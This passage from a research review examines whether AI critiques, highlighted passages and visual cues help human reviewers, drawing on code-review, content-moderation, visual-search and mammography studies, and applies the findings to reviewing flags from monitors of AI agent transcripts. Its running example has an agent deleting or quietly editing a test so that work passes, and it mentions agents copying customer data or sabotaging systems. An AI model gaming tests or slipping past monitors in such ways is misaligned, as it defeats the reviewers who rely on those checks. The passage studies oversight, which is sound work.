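| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that drew a comment, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

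Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The averages in the table give 81%, perhaps because the 89% is an average of the percentages for each review.

Reviewers who had ChatGPT's help reported about four more issues than reviewers who didn't, but no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average, and the final reviews covered a median of 50%, so the reviewers added few planted issues themselves. Subtracting the ChatGPT issues they kept from their totals leaves 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for unassisted reviewers. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because ChatGPT had already reported issues that the reviewers would have found themselves.

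Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that the reviewers found themselves averaged 1.8, and those that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. In one comment, it called a method's logic sound and suggested that more documentation might help.

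The experiment is too small to establish that ChatGPT's review had no effect on finding serious issues. In the researchers' statistical model, the review's estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from halving the odds to doubling them. If unaided reviewers find an issue 50% of the time, reviewers given ChatGPT's review might find it about 33% to 66% of the time. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may be underpowered and ask for replications.

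The extra minutes weren't statistically significant either, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Still, there is no sign that the comments saved time, even in the complete condition. Reviewers in that condition spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes of writing for people who started without any. Those given the complete list had to understand each comment and check it against the code, and they had reason to keep looking because nobody had told them that the list covered every planted issue.

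Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list also tended to comment on the same lines as one another, although a typical review commented on about as many lines in each condition. On one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues when reviewers started from ChatGPT's review. Attention narrows in a similar way in visual search.

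Majority votes, like those used to settle cases in the DeepMind fact-checking study, help most when reviewers make different mistakes. If a monitor sends every reviewer to the same step, the second and third reviewers will add less.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own review before seeing the automated one. That would preserve the reviewers' independence, although it would save no time. The rule is realistic for a 200-line program, but with agent transcripts as long as a novel, a team could apply it only to a sample.

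### A critic that learned from planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI system based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, quoting the relevant code before each comment. OpenAI built it to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. It used those ratings to train ChatGPT, so a bug that a contractor missed could teach the model to write similar bugs.

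Training a critic requires someone to judge its critiques, which is hard when nobody knows whether the code is right. The researchers therefore had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described it as if they had just caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then compared four critiques, including their own description, and rated, among other things, whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it reported bugs that didn't exist. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

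CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who wrote critiques without help did. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example. On bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary output, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also gave contractors a critique by CriticGPT to revise. These teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and raters preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time. The teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though people working alone reported the fewest.

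So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often kept or deleted a comment, and less often added one. The developers in the Tufano study also added few planted issues to those on ChatGPT's list, but they deleted much less, perhaps partly because CriticGPT invented bugs, whereas many of ChatGPT's comments were true but minor.

In a more direct test of human judgment, critiques gave no significant help. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They saw a critique of each, written by an early version of the critic, but couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic to spot. If so, the critiques' quotations from the code were of no use because they pointed to the wrong things.

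Another experiment used answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor who could read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers that were shown with them. Some of the increase comes from choosing answers more likely to have serious problems, which could also be done with a score.

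McAleese and colleagues trained models to score the probability that someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, quoting the faulty part. A team that used only the score would have passed over that code. But the scores and critiques came from models with different training, so this doesn't show that any one model finds more by quoting than by scoring.

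### The price of one more highlight

Longer critiques report more real bugs, but also more that don't exist. CriticGPT's search procedure lets OpenAI adjust this tradeoff without retraining the model.

The procedure begins by writing the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the model to select some code and comment on it. The model does this four times. The reward model picks the two best attempts, and the model must extend each with another quotation, again in four versions. After three such extensions there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

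$$R + \lambda H$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $H$ is the number of highlighted quotations, and $\lambda$ is a weight that OpenAI sets. Suppose that the agent in the deleted-test example had submitted a faulty repair of the discount code, and that the search had produced these three critiques (the numbers are invented):

| Critique | $H$ | $R$ | Total at $\lambda = 0$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.2$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.4$ |
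|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true but minor points | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus the real bug and a quibble | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| The same again, plus two invented bugs | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With no weight on highlights, the program chooses the short critique, which misses the bug. At a weight of 0.2 it chooses the critique that includes the bug, and at 0.4 it chooses one that also includes two invented bugs. The program accepts an extra highlight if it lowers the reward by less than the weight $\lambda$. Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward by 0.15 per highlight, and going from four to six lowers it by 0.30 per highlight, so the choice changes at weights of 0.15 and 0.30.

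OpenAI tried four weights, which gave CriticGPT averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one that averaged four as its standard setting. Comprehensiveness and false claims both rose with the number of highlights. Human-machine teams did better than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings, making fewer false claims for the same comprehensiveness. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help contractors most, because finding out would have required collecting separate training data for each.

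The search forces a quotation at the start, so even a critique of perfect code contains at least one highlight. A monitor built this way would need a separate signal for whether anything was wrong. McAleese and colleagues also used short programs that could usually be reviewed without looking at other files, and they didn't investigate bugs that extend over many lines.

### Comments in daily use

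Google's AutoCommenter, a language model that checks code against the company's style guides, points the reader to a line and gives a short explanation and a link to the rule. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized test in July 2023 in which about half of Google's developers received its comments. The researchers found no significant change in the total length of reviews, the active time spent on them, or the number of exchanges between author and reviewer. But developers wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they looked up the rules less often.

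AutoCommenter was unlikely to change those averages much, because Google expected it to comment on only about 4% of changed files, and its comments were about good style rather than serious bugs. The test supports the claim that such comments do no harm more strongly than the claim that precise locations have no effect on speed.

Code authors resolved about 40% of the comments. The researchers estimated this by comparing 6,000 pairs of early and final versions of files, and found that the comment had disappeared in 50% of them. They inspected 40 of those cases by hand and found that the author had actually addressed the comment in 80%, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

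Before the test, Google hid AutoCommenter's comments on lines that the author hadn't changed, because developers rarely act on them. In the company's past reviews, these would have made up 80% of the tool's comments, and many were correct. Google also started with a confidence threshold of 0.98, then found that about 80% of the comments below it were right. A single threshold suited some rules but suppressed almost all comments for others, so Google set one for each rule. An agent monitor that checks for several kinds of misconduct may also need a separate threshold for each kind.

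Developers gave favorable ratings to only 54% of the comments they rated. Even when a comment gave an exact location, they disliked it if it linked to a long page covering several rules, which made it hard to tell what was wrong, or if it was correct but petty, such as a note that a sentence in a code comment had no period. Suppressing 17 of the rules raised the favorable share of past comments to 66%. Google then suppressed five more and rewrote the most common explanations, which brought the share to the 80% target it had set for the wider release.

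*DeputyDev* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant significantly shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that reviews took 23% less time per proposed change and 40% less per line of code. The trial had far more participants than Tufano and colleagues' study and used real changes, so their finding that reviewers saved no time shouldn't be treated as a general rule. But shorter reviews are an improvement only if reviewers still catch the serious bugs, and reviewers can also finish sooner because they trust the assistant and stop looking.

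### When is a comment worth making?

OpenAI now reviews all its own proposed code changes with a successor to CriticGPT, which can search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because people bypass a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize

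$$V = P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The first term is the expected benefit of catching a real problem. The reader pays the cost of verification whether or not the comment is right, and a wrong comment does further damage, for instance when the author "repairs" working code. Here are two comments on the discount code, with invented costs in minutes of work:

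| | Discount can make a price negative | Sentence in a code comment lacks a period |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the comment is correct | 80% | 95% |
| Cost saved if correct | 120 | 1 |
| Cost of verification | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 20 | 5 |
| Value | 96 − 10 − 4 = **+82** | 0.95 − 2 − 0.25 = **−1.3** |

The comment about the period is more likely to be correct but not worth making. Setting $V$ to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment pays for itself:

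$$P^* = \frac{C_{\text{human verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

For the discount bug this is 30/140, or about 21%. For the missing period it is 7/6, which is more than 1, so even certainty wouldn't justify the comment.

The formula also explains much of what went wrong with Google's file warnings. Suppose the monitor flags the discount bug with the same confidence but names only the file, and the reviewer needs 100 minutes to find the fault instead of 10. The value falls from +82 to −8 solely because checking takes longer.

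By the formula, agent monitoring can tolerate much lower precision than OpenAI wants in code review. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, about 15% of the flagged ones were bad. If checking a flag takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, a flag is worth sending whenever catching a bad transcript saves more than 180 minutes of work. Sabotage or a deleted database would easily cause more work than that. But flags would save less work if so many false alarms led reviewers to discount them.

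The formula values each comment separately, so it leaves out any effect on how reviewers read the rest of the code. The Tufano experiment suggests that comments draw attention away from that code. A comment valued at 82 minutes on its own would not be worth having if it led the reviewer to overlook a security hole further down. Estimating this effect would require an experiment that compares what reviewers find outside the marked lines with and without the marks.

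Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for changes that people wrote and 46% for changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely. The reviewer commented on 36% of the agent's changes. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures show that developers find many comments worth acting on, but they measure neither precision nor recall. An author may follow a mistaken comment because that is easier than arguing with it, or ignore a correct one because the bug is minor. The figures also leave out bugs that the reviewer never mentions. Agent monitoring has no exact equivalent, since nobody can revise a finished transcript. The closest measure would be the share of flags that reviewers uphold, which has the same weakness if reviewers uphold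 flags too readily.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. The preference for precision makes that mistake more dangerous, because a reviewer that comments only on fairly certain bugs will leave more real ones unflagged. OpenAI trains its coding models with separate checkers that put catching bugs ahead of avoiding false alarms, in a setting where false alarms waste no one's time.

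### What 2026 has added

AI review is now routine. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, of whom 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Among those who described how they used it, 25% had it help them decide which parts of the work to look at first. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. People with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI, so the survey can't show that AI added to their load.

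People also seem to be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, with or without traces of AI authorship. The paper takes this as a hint of reduced attention, but AI comments might also have dealt with the small points before a person reviewed the change, or changes might have grown longer.

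*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier AI reviewers commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance. It describes Spotlight, a Meta feature that shows people which parts of a code change to look at. A model proposes risky regions, Spotlight rejects those that fail any of five checks, and the reader sees the few most severe, each with a reason. On about 300 past changes, Spotlight scored 2.4 times as high as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment at all. This result doesn't measure what people notice after reading Spotlight's list.

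The same system also gives each change a drift score from 0 to 100 that measures how far the code departs from the developer's request. In the rollout, these scores reduced the misalignment between code and request by an additional 5.76 points. The score covers the whole change, like Google's old file warning, but it comes from comparing the code with a list of what the developer wanted. A developer who sees a high score can check the code against the request for anything missing or extra. In the deleted-test example, the deletion would count as an unrequested change.

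None of this replaces the experiment with 29 developers. In October, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still based its warning against trusting AI reviews too much on a controlled study with the same findings. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), published in July, describes developers' responses to AI review comments as underexplored.

AI reviewers have improved much since GPT-4, and a current one would surely report more than 42% of the planted issues, so the complete condition is the better guide to how people would use it. Human reviewers in that condition kept the comments they were given and so ended up with all the planted issues, but they took no less time. Their list, however, included every planted issue and no false comments. A strong AI reviewer today might report nineteen out of twenty serious issues, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would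 find the twentieth.

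## Do highlighted passages help content moderators?

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social platform break its rules. They know those rules well and see the same kinds of violation every day, as a professional reviewer of agent transcripts might. But they work much faster than code reviewers. An experienced moderator takes about 18 seconds to judge a post.

### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

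*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations make moderators faster. Twenty-five experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. They saw only the post in one setting, and in another they also saw a description of the policy rule it supposedly broke.

In the third setting, the screen highlighted spans of the post and labeled each one. In the post "immigrants are parasites," for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. No moderator saw the same post twice, and the researchers varied the order of the settings and which posts appeared in each.

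| Added to the post | Change in time per post | Moderators faster | No clear change | Moderators slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 seconds | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged spans | −1.34 seconds | 9 | 13 | 3 |

The tags cut the average time of 18.14 seconds per post by 7.4%, so a moderator could judge about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. Allowing for chance, the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds per post. The rule saved no time, presumably because these moderators already knew it. In a survey afterward, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, 12% said they had ignored it, and 60% said they had used the tags consistently.

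This result is a reason to be cautious about the proposal in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) to have models highlight relevant policy clauses for human review. Seeing the relevant clause may help a new moderator, but an experienced one mainly needs to know which words in the post the clause applies to.

The effect varied widely around the average. With the tags, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster and 12% significantly slower. All three who slowed down had started with the tagged posts. Of the nine who started with tags, only two sped up, compared with seven of the other 16. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, so they may have needed time to adjust to whichever setting came first. Because the researchers rotated the order, this should have had little effect on the average, but a team that tried highlights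 for one afternoon could easily conclude that they slow people down.

### How good were the tags?

Calabrese and colleagues took the tags from human annotations and added errors to imitate a model. Of the posts in each setting, 80% broke the policy and had correct tags, 10% broke it but had wrong tags, and 10% were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations. The researchers didn't use the best tagging model then available, which had an F1 of about 53%, because so many wrong explanations would have hidden the effect of correct ones. The 7.4% saving therefore came from mostly accurate tags, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain with a less accurate tagger.

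The tags did not significantly change accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. But wrong tags on violating posts were unlikely to reveal over-reliance, because a moderator who believed them would still have answered "violation." Only the 80 harmless posts in each setting could have led a moderator who trusted the tags to the wrong verdict.

Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. Since 90% of the posts broke the policy, a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The answers counted as correct came from crowdworkers, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as the standard, so in some of the cases counted as moderator errors, the crowdworkers may have been wrong.

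Highlights can save more time in other tasks. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions nearly 25% faster when highlights linked the answer to facts in the question. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Explanations for the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of bad explanations more directly in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. For each of 100 tweets, they had GPT-3, an early large language model, explain why the tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, regardless of its original label. Then 2,400 crowdworkers rated the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5, with or without these explanations.

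| Original label | No explanation | "Hateful" explanation | "Not hateful" explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

An explanation for the wrong verdict moved the average rating about 0.4 to 0.5 points toward that verdict. Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure is less reliable because it compares the majority view of three people who saw an explanation with that of three others who didn't, and some labels would have changed simply because different people rated the tweets. The explanations were also deliberately one-sided, so 20% isn't the error rate to expect from a monitor that is usually right.

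Showing both explanations barely changed the average ratings. A more detailed version of the paired explanations reduced misclassifications, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll to the end. Moderators who spend 18 seconds on a post would not have time to read that much.

Some weak evidence suggests that model hints don't always sway people. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators of hateful posts that combined text and images agreed with each other about as much when they saw a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as when they didn't (0.57). If everyone had followed the hints, agreement should have risen. But the two figures come from different posts and measure only agreement, so the hints could still have made people less accurate.

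Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a clearer benefit from showing people arguments for more than one side. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third group had no AI help.

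| What people saw | Right law chosen when the AI was right | Right law chosen when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong is far too large to be. On these figures, the single suggestion would lead to more correct choices than the arguments only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. However, the single suggestion was quicker when the AI was right, with a median decision time of 204 seconds, compared with 236 seconds for the arguments.

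The experiment provides little evidence about false accusations, because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people who reported harmless posts. Reviewers of agent transcripts would first have to decide whether a violation occurred.

### Violations with no offending words

Some toxic posts have no clear passage to highlight. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) examined two collections of posts in which annotators had marked the toxic words. In one collection, 6.1% of the toxic posts had no marked span; in the other, 1.8% had none. The annotators had either disagreed about which words were toxic or agreed that no particular words were responsible.

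*WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives an example that looks more like disagreement. A comment calls some people "silver spoon parasites," but none of its words are marked. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much hate is implied. They also exclude posts where annotators marked a rude word but the real offense was in what the post implied.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of implicit toxicity. People can state something harmful without using toxic words, or they can say one thing and imply another. For example, a claim that one race invented civilization contains no insult, but it implies that other races are inferior. Highlighting "invented civilization" would show a moderator where to look but not why the claim is objectionable.

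To capture such cases, Schouten and colleagues had annotators read each comment in its Reddit thread and record what it implied about whom, and whether the commenter appeared to believe, want or intend it. Annotators still marked the spans that identified those people and the spans that said something about them. They sometimes disagreed about what a comment implied, and often both readings were defensible. In those cases, even a perfect monitor could not give a single correct explanation.

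The context a moderator needs depends on why a post's words aren't enough to judge it. "Another triumph for our brave neighbors" could be praise or sarcasm, so a moderator needs to see the comment it answers. If one account replies "Nice house" to the same person under ten different photos, each reply is harmless on its own, but together they may be a threat, so a moderator needs to see all ten side by side, with their dates. A person reviewing an AI agent needs a similar list of steps when a fault is spread over several of them, such as a forbidden bank transfer split into small ones.

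A written explanation of the stereotype a post implies can help moderators. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave 454 crowdworkers 30 posts to moderate. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't. The 20 hard posts were ones that an automated toxicity classifier had misjudged. Some workers saw no explanation, some saw only the name of the targeted group, and others saw a full explanation of the implied stereotype, written by either experts or GPT-3.5.

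Expert explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues report a 2.4-point gain from GPT-3.5's explanations, but other figures in the paper suggest there was none. People were right 64.1% of the time with expert explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. The 7.2-point gain implies that they were right about 56.9% of the time without help. GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten posts correctly. When it called one toxic post harmless, 39.8% of people who saw its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

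Full explanations added four to five seconds to a median of 10.6 seconds per post. Naming only the targeted group added about four seconds without improving accuracy, and more people found the task mentally demanding than with the full explanation (56% versus 41%). The partial hint seems to have made people think harder without showing them what to consider. Tags saved the Snapchat moderators time, but most of the posts they reviewed were violations that could be tied to specific words.

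### Hiding the offensive words

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tried hiding or softening the offensive words. They hoped to spare moderators distress, but their experiment also offers evidence of how much people depend on explicit language. Eighty people, 11 of them with experience as moderators, judged 100 Korean news comments, half of which were hateful. There were four groups of 20:

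| What people saw | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, with targets and offensive expressions marked | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Targets hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Offensive expressions softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
| Both changes, with originals available on a click | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

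(The accuracy figures and the share of hateful comments deleted imply the figures for harmless comments.)

The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments deleted were not statistically significant. The last group deleted the most hateful comments, but it also deleted more harmless ones, so it seems to have been stricter rather than better at judging comments. Softening the language made people significantly slower. It also did not protect them as intended, since all four groups finished the task in similarly low spirits.

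In interviews, people who could see the original expressions often said they had based their decisions on them. One believed that word choice could decide whether a comment should stay, even if the content was the same. People who saw softened expressions more often described weighing the comment as a whole. But hiding the original words sometimes concealed that a comment had used a slur to name its target. Some people who had kept such comments wanted to delete them once they learned the original wording.

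Every group saw marked or altered comments, so we can't tell from the experiment whether marking helps. The first group saw the offensive expressions underlined and still left 38% of the hateful comments in place. Individual deletion rates for hateful comments in that group ranged from 5% to 98%. Everyone in the group could see the underlined words, so much of that variation probably reflects disagreement about what counts as hate speech, which better highlighting would not resolve.

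Reviewers of agents may similarly depend on explicit words. "Delete test_discount" looks alarming, but a small edit that makes the same test pass whatever the software does can look like ordinary work, even though the company loses the test's protection either way. If the monitor quotes the edit, it also has to explain what the edit does.

### A label or an excerpt

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest comparisons between a bare verdict and localized evidence in moderation, although the verdict was a yes-or-no label instead of a numerical score. In the study, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a judgment from one demographic group of human annotators. In some rounds, they saw nothing else. In others, they also saw an AI's label, a list of features found in the text, or a short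 excerpt with a named pattern, such as "promotes violence," and a one-sentence explanation.

People were right 60.9% of the time with the excerpt and explanation, 48.2% with the AI's label, 48.0% with the list of features, and 49.8% with none of these. Guo and colleagues had trained the model that produced the excerpts to point out what human annotators had missed, so the result doesn't show that other excerpts would work as well. The excerpt and explanation also appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

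The judgment that everyone could already see matched the majority view of all annotators, which served as the correct answer, 84.7% of the time across the dataset. If the conversations in the experiment were typical of the dataset, people who copied that judgment would have done far better than people who had the excerpts. But copying would be a poor policy for someone reviewing an agent monitor's flags if most of them were false alarms.

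## What do reviewers miss outside the marked places?

A mark on step 41 lets a reviewer find the deletion without reading the other 59 steps. But if one of those steps contains a second fault, the reviewer is less likely to notice it. Psychologists have studied this tradeoff for decades in people searching landscapes, luggage X-rays and breast scans. They call a mark or arrow that directs attention a cue.

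Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a simple model of search. A person inspects $N$ items one at a time, spends time $t$ on each, and needs a further time $a$ to respond. The expected search times are

$$T_{\text{no cue}} = a + \frac{tN}{2} \qquad T_{\text{correct cue}} = a + t$$

because an unaided person finds the target halfway through on average, while a correct cue leads straight to it. With 60 steps, 10 seconds per step and 5 seconds to respond, the times are 305 and 15 seconds. All of the saving comes from steps that the person doesn't inspect.

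In the deleted-test run, a reviewer who starts at the beginning reads 40 other steps before reaching the deletion, while one who follows the mark and reads steps 36 to 46 sees only ten. If a second fault were equally likely to be at any of the other 59 steps, the first reviewer would have read that step in 68% of cases and the second in 17%.

### The device beside the tank

A cue can also make people miss things close to the place it marks. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them Army personnel, search hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. The targets were camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed toward every tank and half the mines, but never toward a soldier.

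In a tenth of the trials, the scene also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it. The researchers made it stand out from the background more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The mines are the clearest measure of the arrow's benefit, because they appeared both with and without one. People found mines much faster with the arrow, though the number they found did not differ significantly. But they found the nuclear device only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72% when it was near an uncued soldier.

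When people found the device, they found it faster near a tank than near a soldier. They seem to have either noticed it on the way to the tank or not noticed it at all. Each trial ended once a person had reported one object, so anyone who reported the tank first could not go on to find the device. Part of the 19-point difference may therefore come from stopping early. A reviewer who confirms the deletion at step 41 and then closes the transcript also stops early.

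### Does it matter whether people expect a second target?

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) defines inattentional blindness as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task. In the best-known example, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video miss a person in a gorilla suit. The nuclear device doesn't fit this definition, because people knew it might appear. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on medical settings and concluded that most did not clearly distinguish inattentional blindness from other kinds of oversight.

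*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) compared repeated and one-time surprises in a video game where people watched for threats and clicked on them. In the first experiment, cues pointed to the common threats, and a rare, uncued threat appeared repeatedly. The cues helped people find the common threats and did not reliably make them worse at finding the rare one. In the second experiment, each person encountered the rare threat only once, and people with cues missed it more often than people without them. Even cues that carried no useful information had this effect. In a third experiment, in virtual reality, people with informative cues again missed the rare threat more often, but people with uninformative cues did about as well as people with none.

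Warden also ran three experiments, one on a desktop screen, one on an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less common, more important target, which never was. In all three, people missed the important target slightly more often when the routine one was cued. The difference was not significant even with all the data combined. The plausible range ran from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more, so an increase as large as the 19 points that Yeh and colleagues found is unlikely in these tasks.

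The harm from cues that pointed to the wrong object was much clearer, with error rates rising sharply in all three experiments. On this evidence, following a bad cue is a more consistent problem than overlooking something because of a good one, though few of Warden's trials contained the important target.

A description of what to look for can also narrow a search. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients, while two colleagues told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. In another case, 11 of 12 eye doctors told to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. A monitor's label of "test tampering" could similarly help a reviewer find other tampered tests but make them less likely to notice that the agent had also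 copied customer data.

### Nineteen radiologists and 340 marks

Breast-cancer screening offers evidence from professionals, where software has marked suspicious places on mammograms (breast X-rays) for more than two decades. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested a system from the company CADx with 19 radiologists in Italy. The radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. All the women had originally received a negative result, but doctors found cancer in 31 of them within the next two years. One to two weeks after the first reading, the radiologists read the same mammograms again with printouts of the software's marks.

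They identified the cancer in 42.1% of cancer readings, up from 32.2%. They also recommended a recall for more tests in 23.9% of readings of healthy women, up from 16.9%. The software had made 340 marks, almost three per woman, with at least one mark for 82% of the healthy women.

Both rates would rise if the marks simply made radiologists more willing to recall people. A standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates that willingness from the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. If $H$ is the share of cancers recalled and $F$ the share of healthy women recalled, then

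$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that people recall both groups equally often. Applied to the combined readings, the formula gives 0.49 without marks and 0.51 with them. By this measure, the marks made the radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling which ones had cancer. They did somewhat better on the 11 cancers that a careful reader could have seen at the time, where identification rose from 50.2% to 62.6%.

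The main figures also depend on a counting rule. Ciatto and colleagues assumed that marks could only add recalls, so if a radiologist recalled a woman at the first reading but not at the second, they still counted her as recalled. They did this because the manufacturer meant the marks to reveal overlooked places, not to overrule a radiologist's own suspicions.

Many of the radiologists seem to have taken an unmarked place as a sign that nothing was there. The software failed to mark 16 of the cancers. The radiologists had suspected those cancers in 77 of 304 readings without the software, but in only 31 with it. If we count what they reported at the second reading, they identified cancer in at most 202 of 589 readings, not 248. That is 34.3%, barely above the original 32.2%. Recalls of healthy women may have fallen for the same reason, so this doesn't show that the marks made the radiologists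 worse overall.

### Marks that vary with the score

Version 5.0 of R2's ImageChecker builds a score into its marks by drawing them larger where it finds stronger evidence of cancer. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied this version in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Readers examined each mammogram alone and noted anything suspicious before they saw the marks.

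The readers recalled 82% of the cancers that had a correctly placed mark and 15% of those without one. Most of that difference probably comes from how visible the cancers were. The software had correctly marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 17% of those diagnosed later, many of which may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening.

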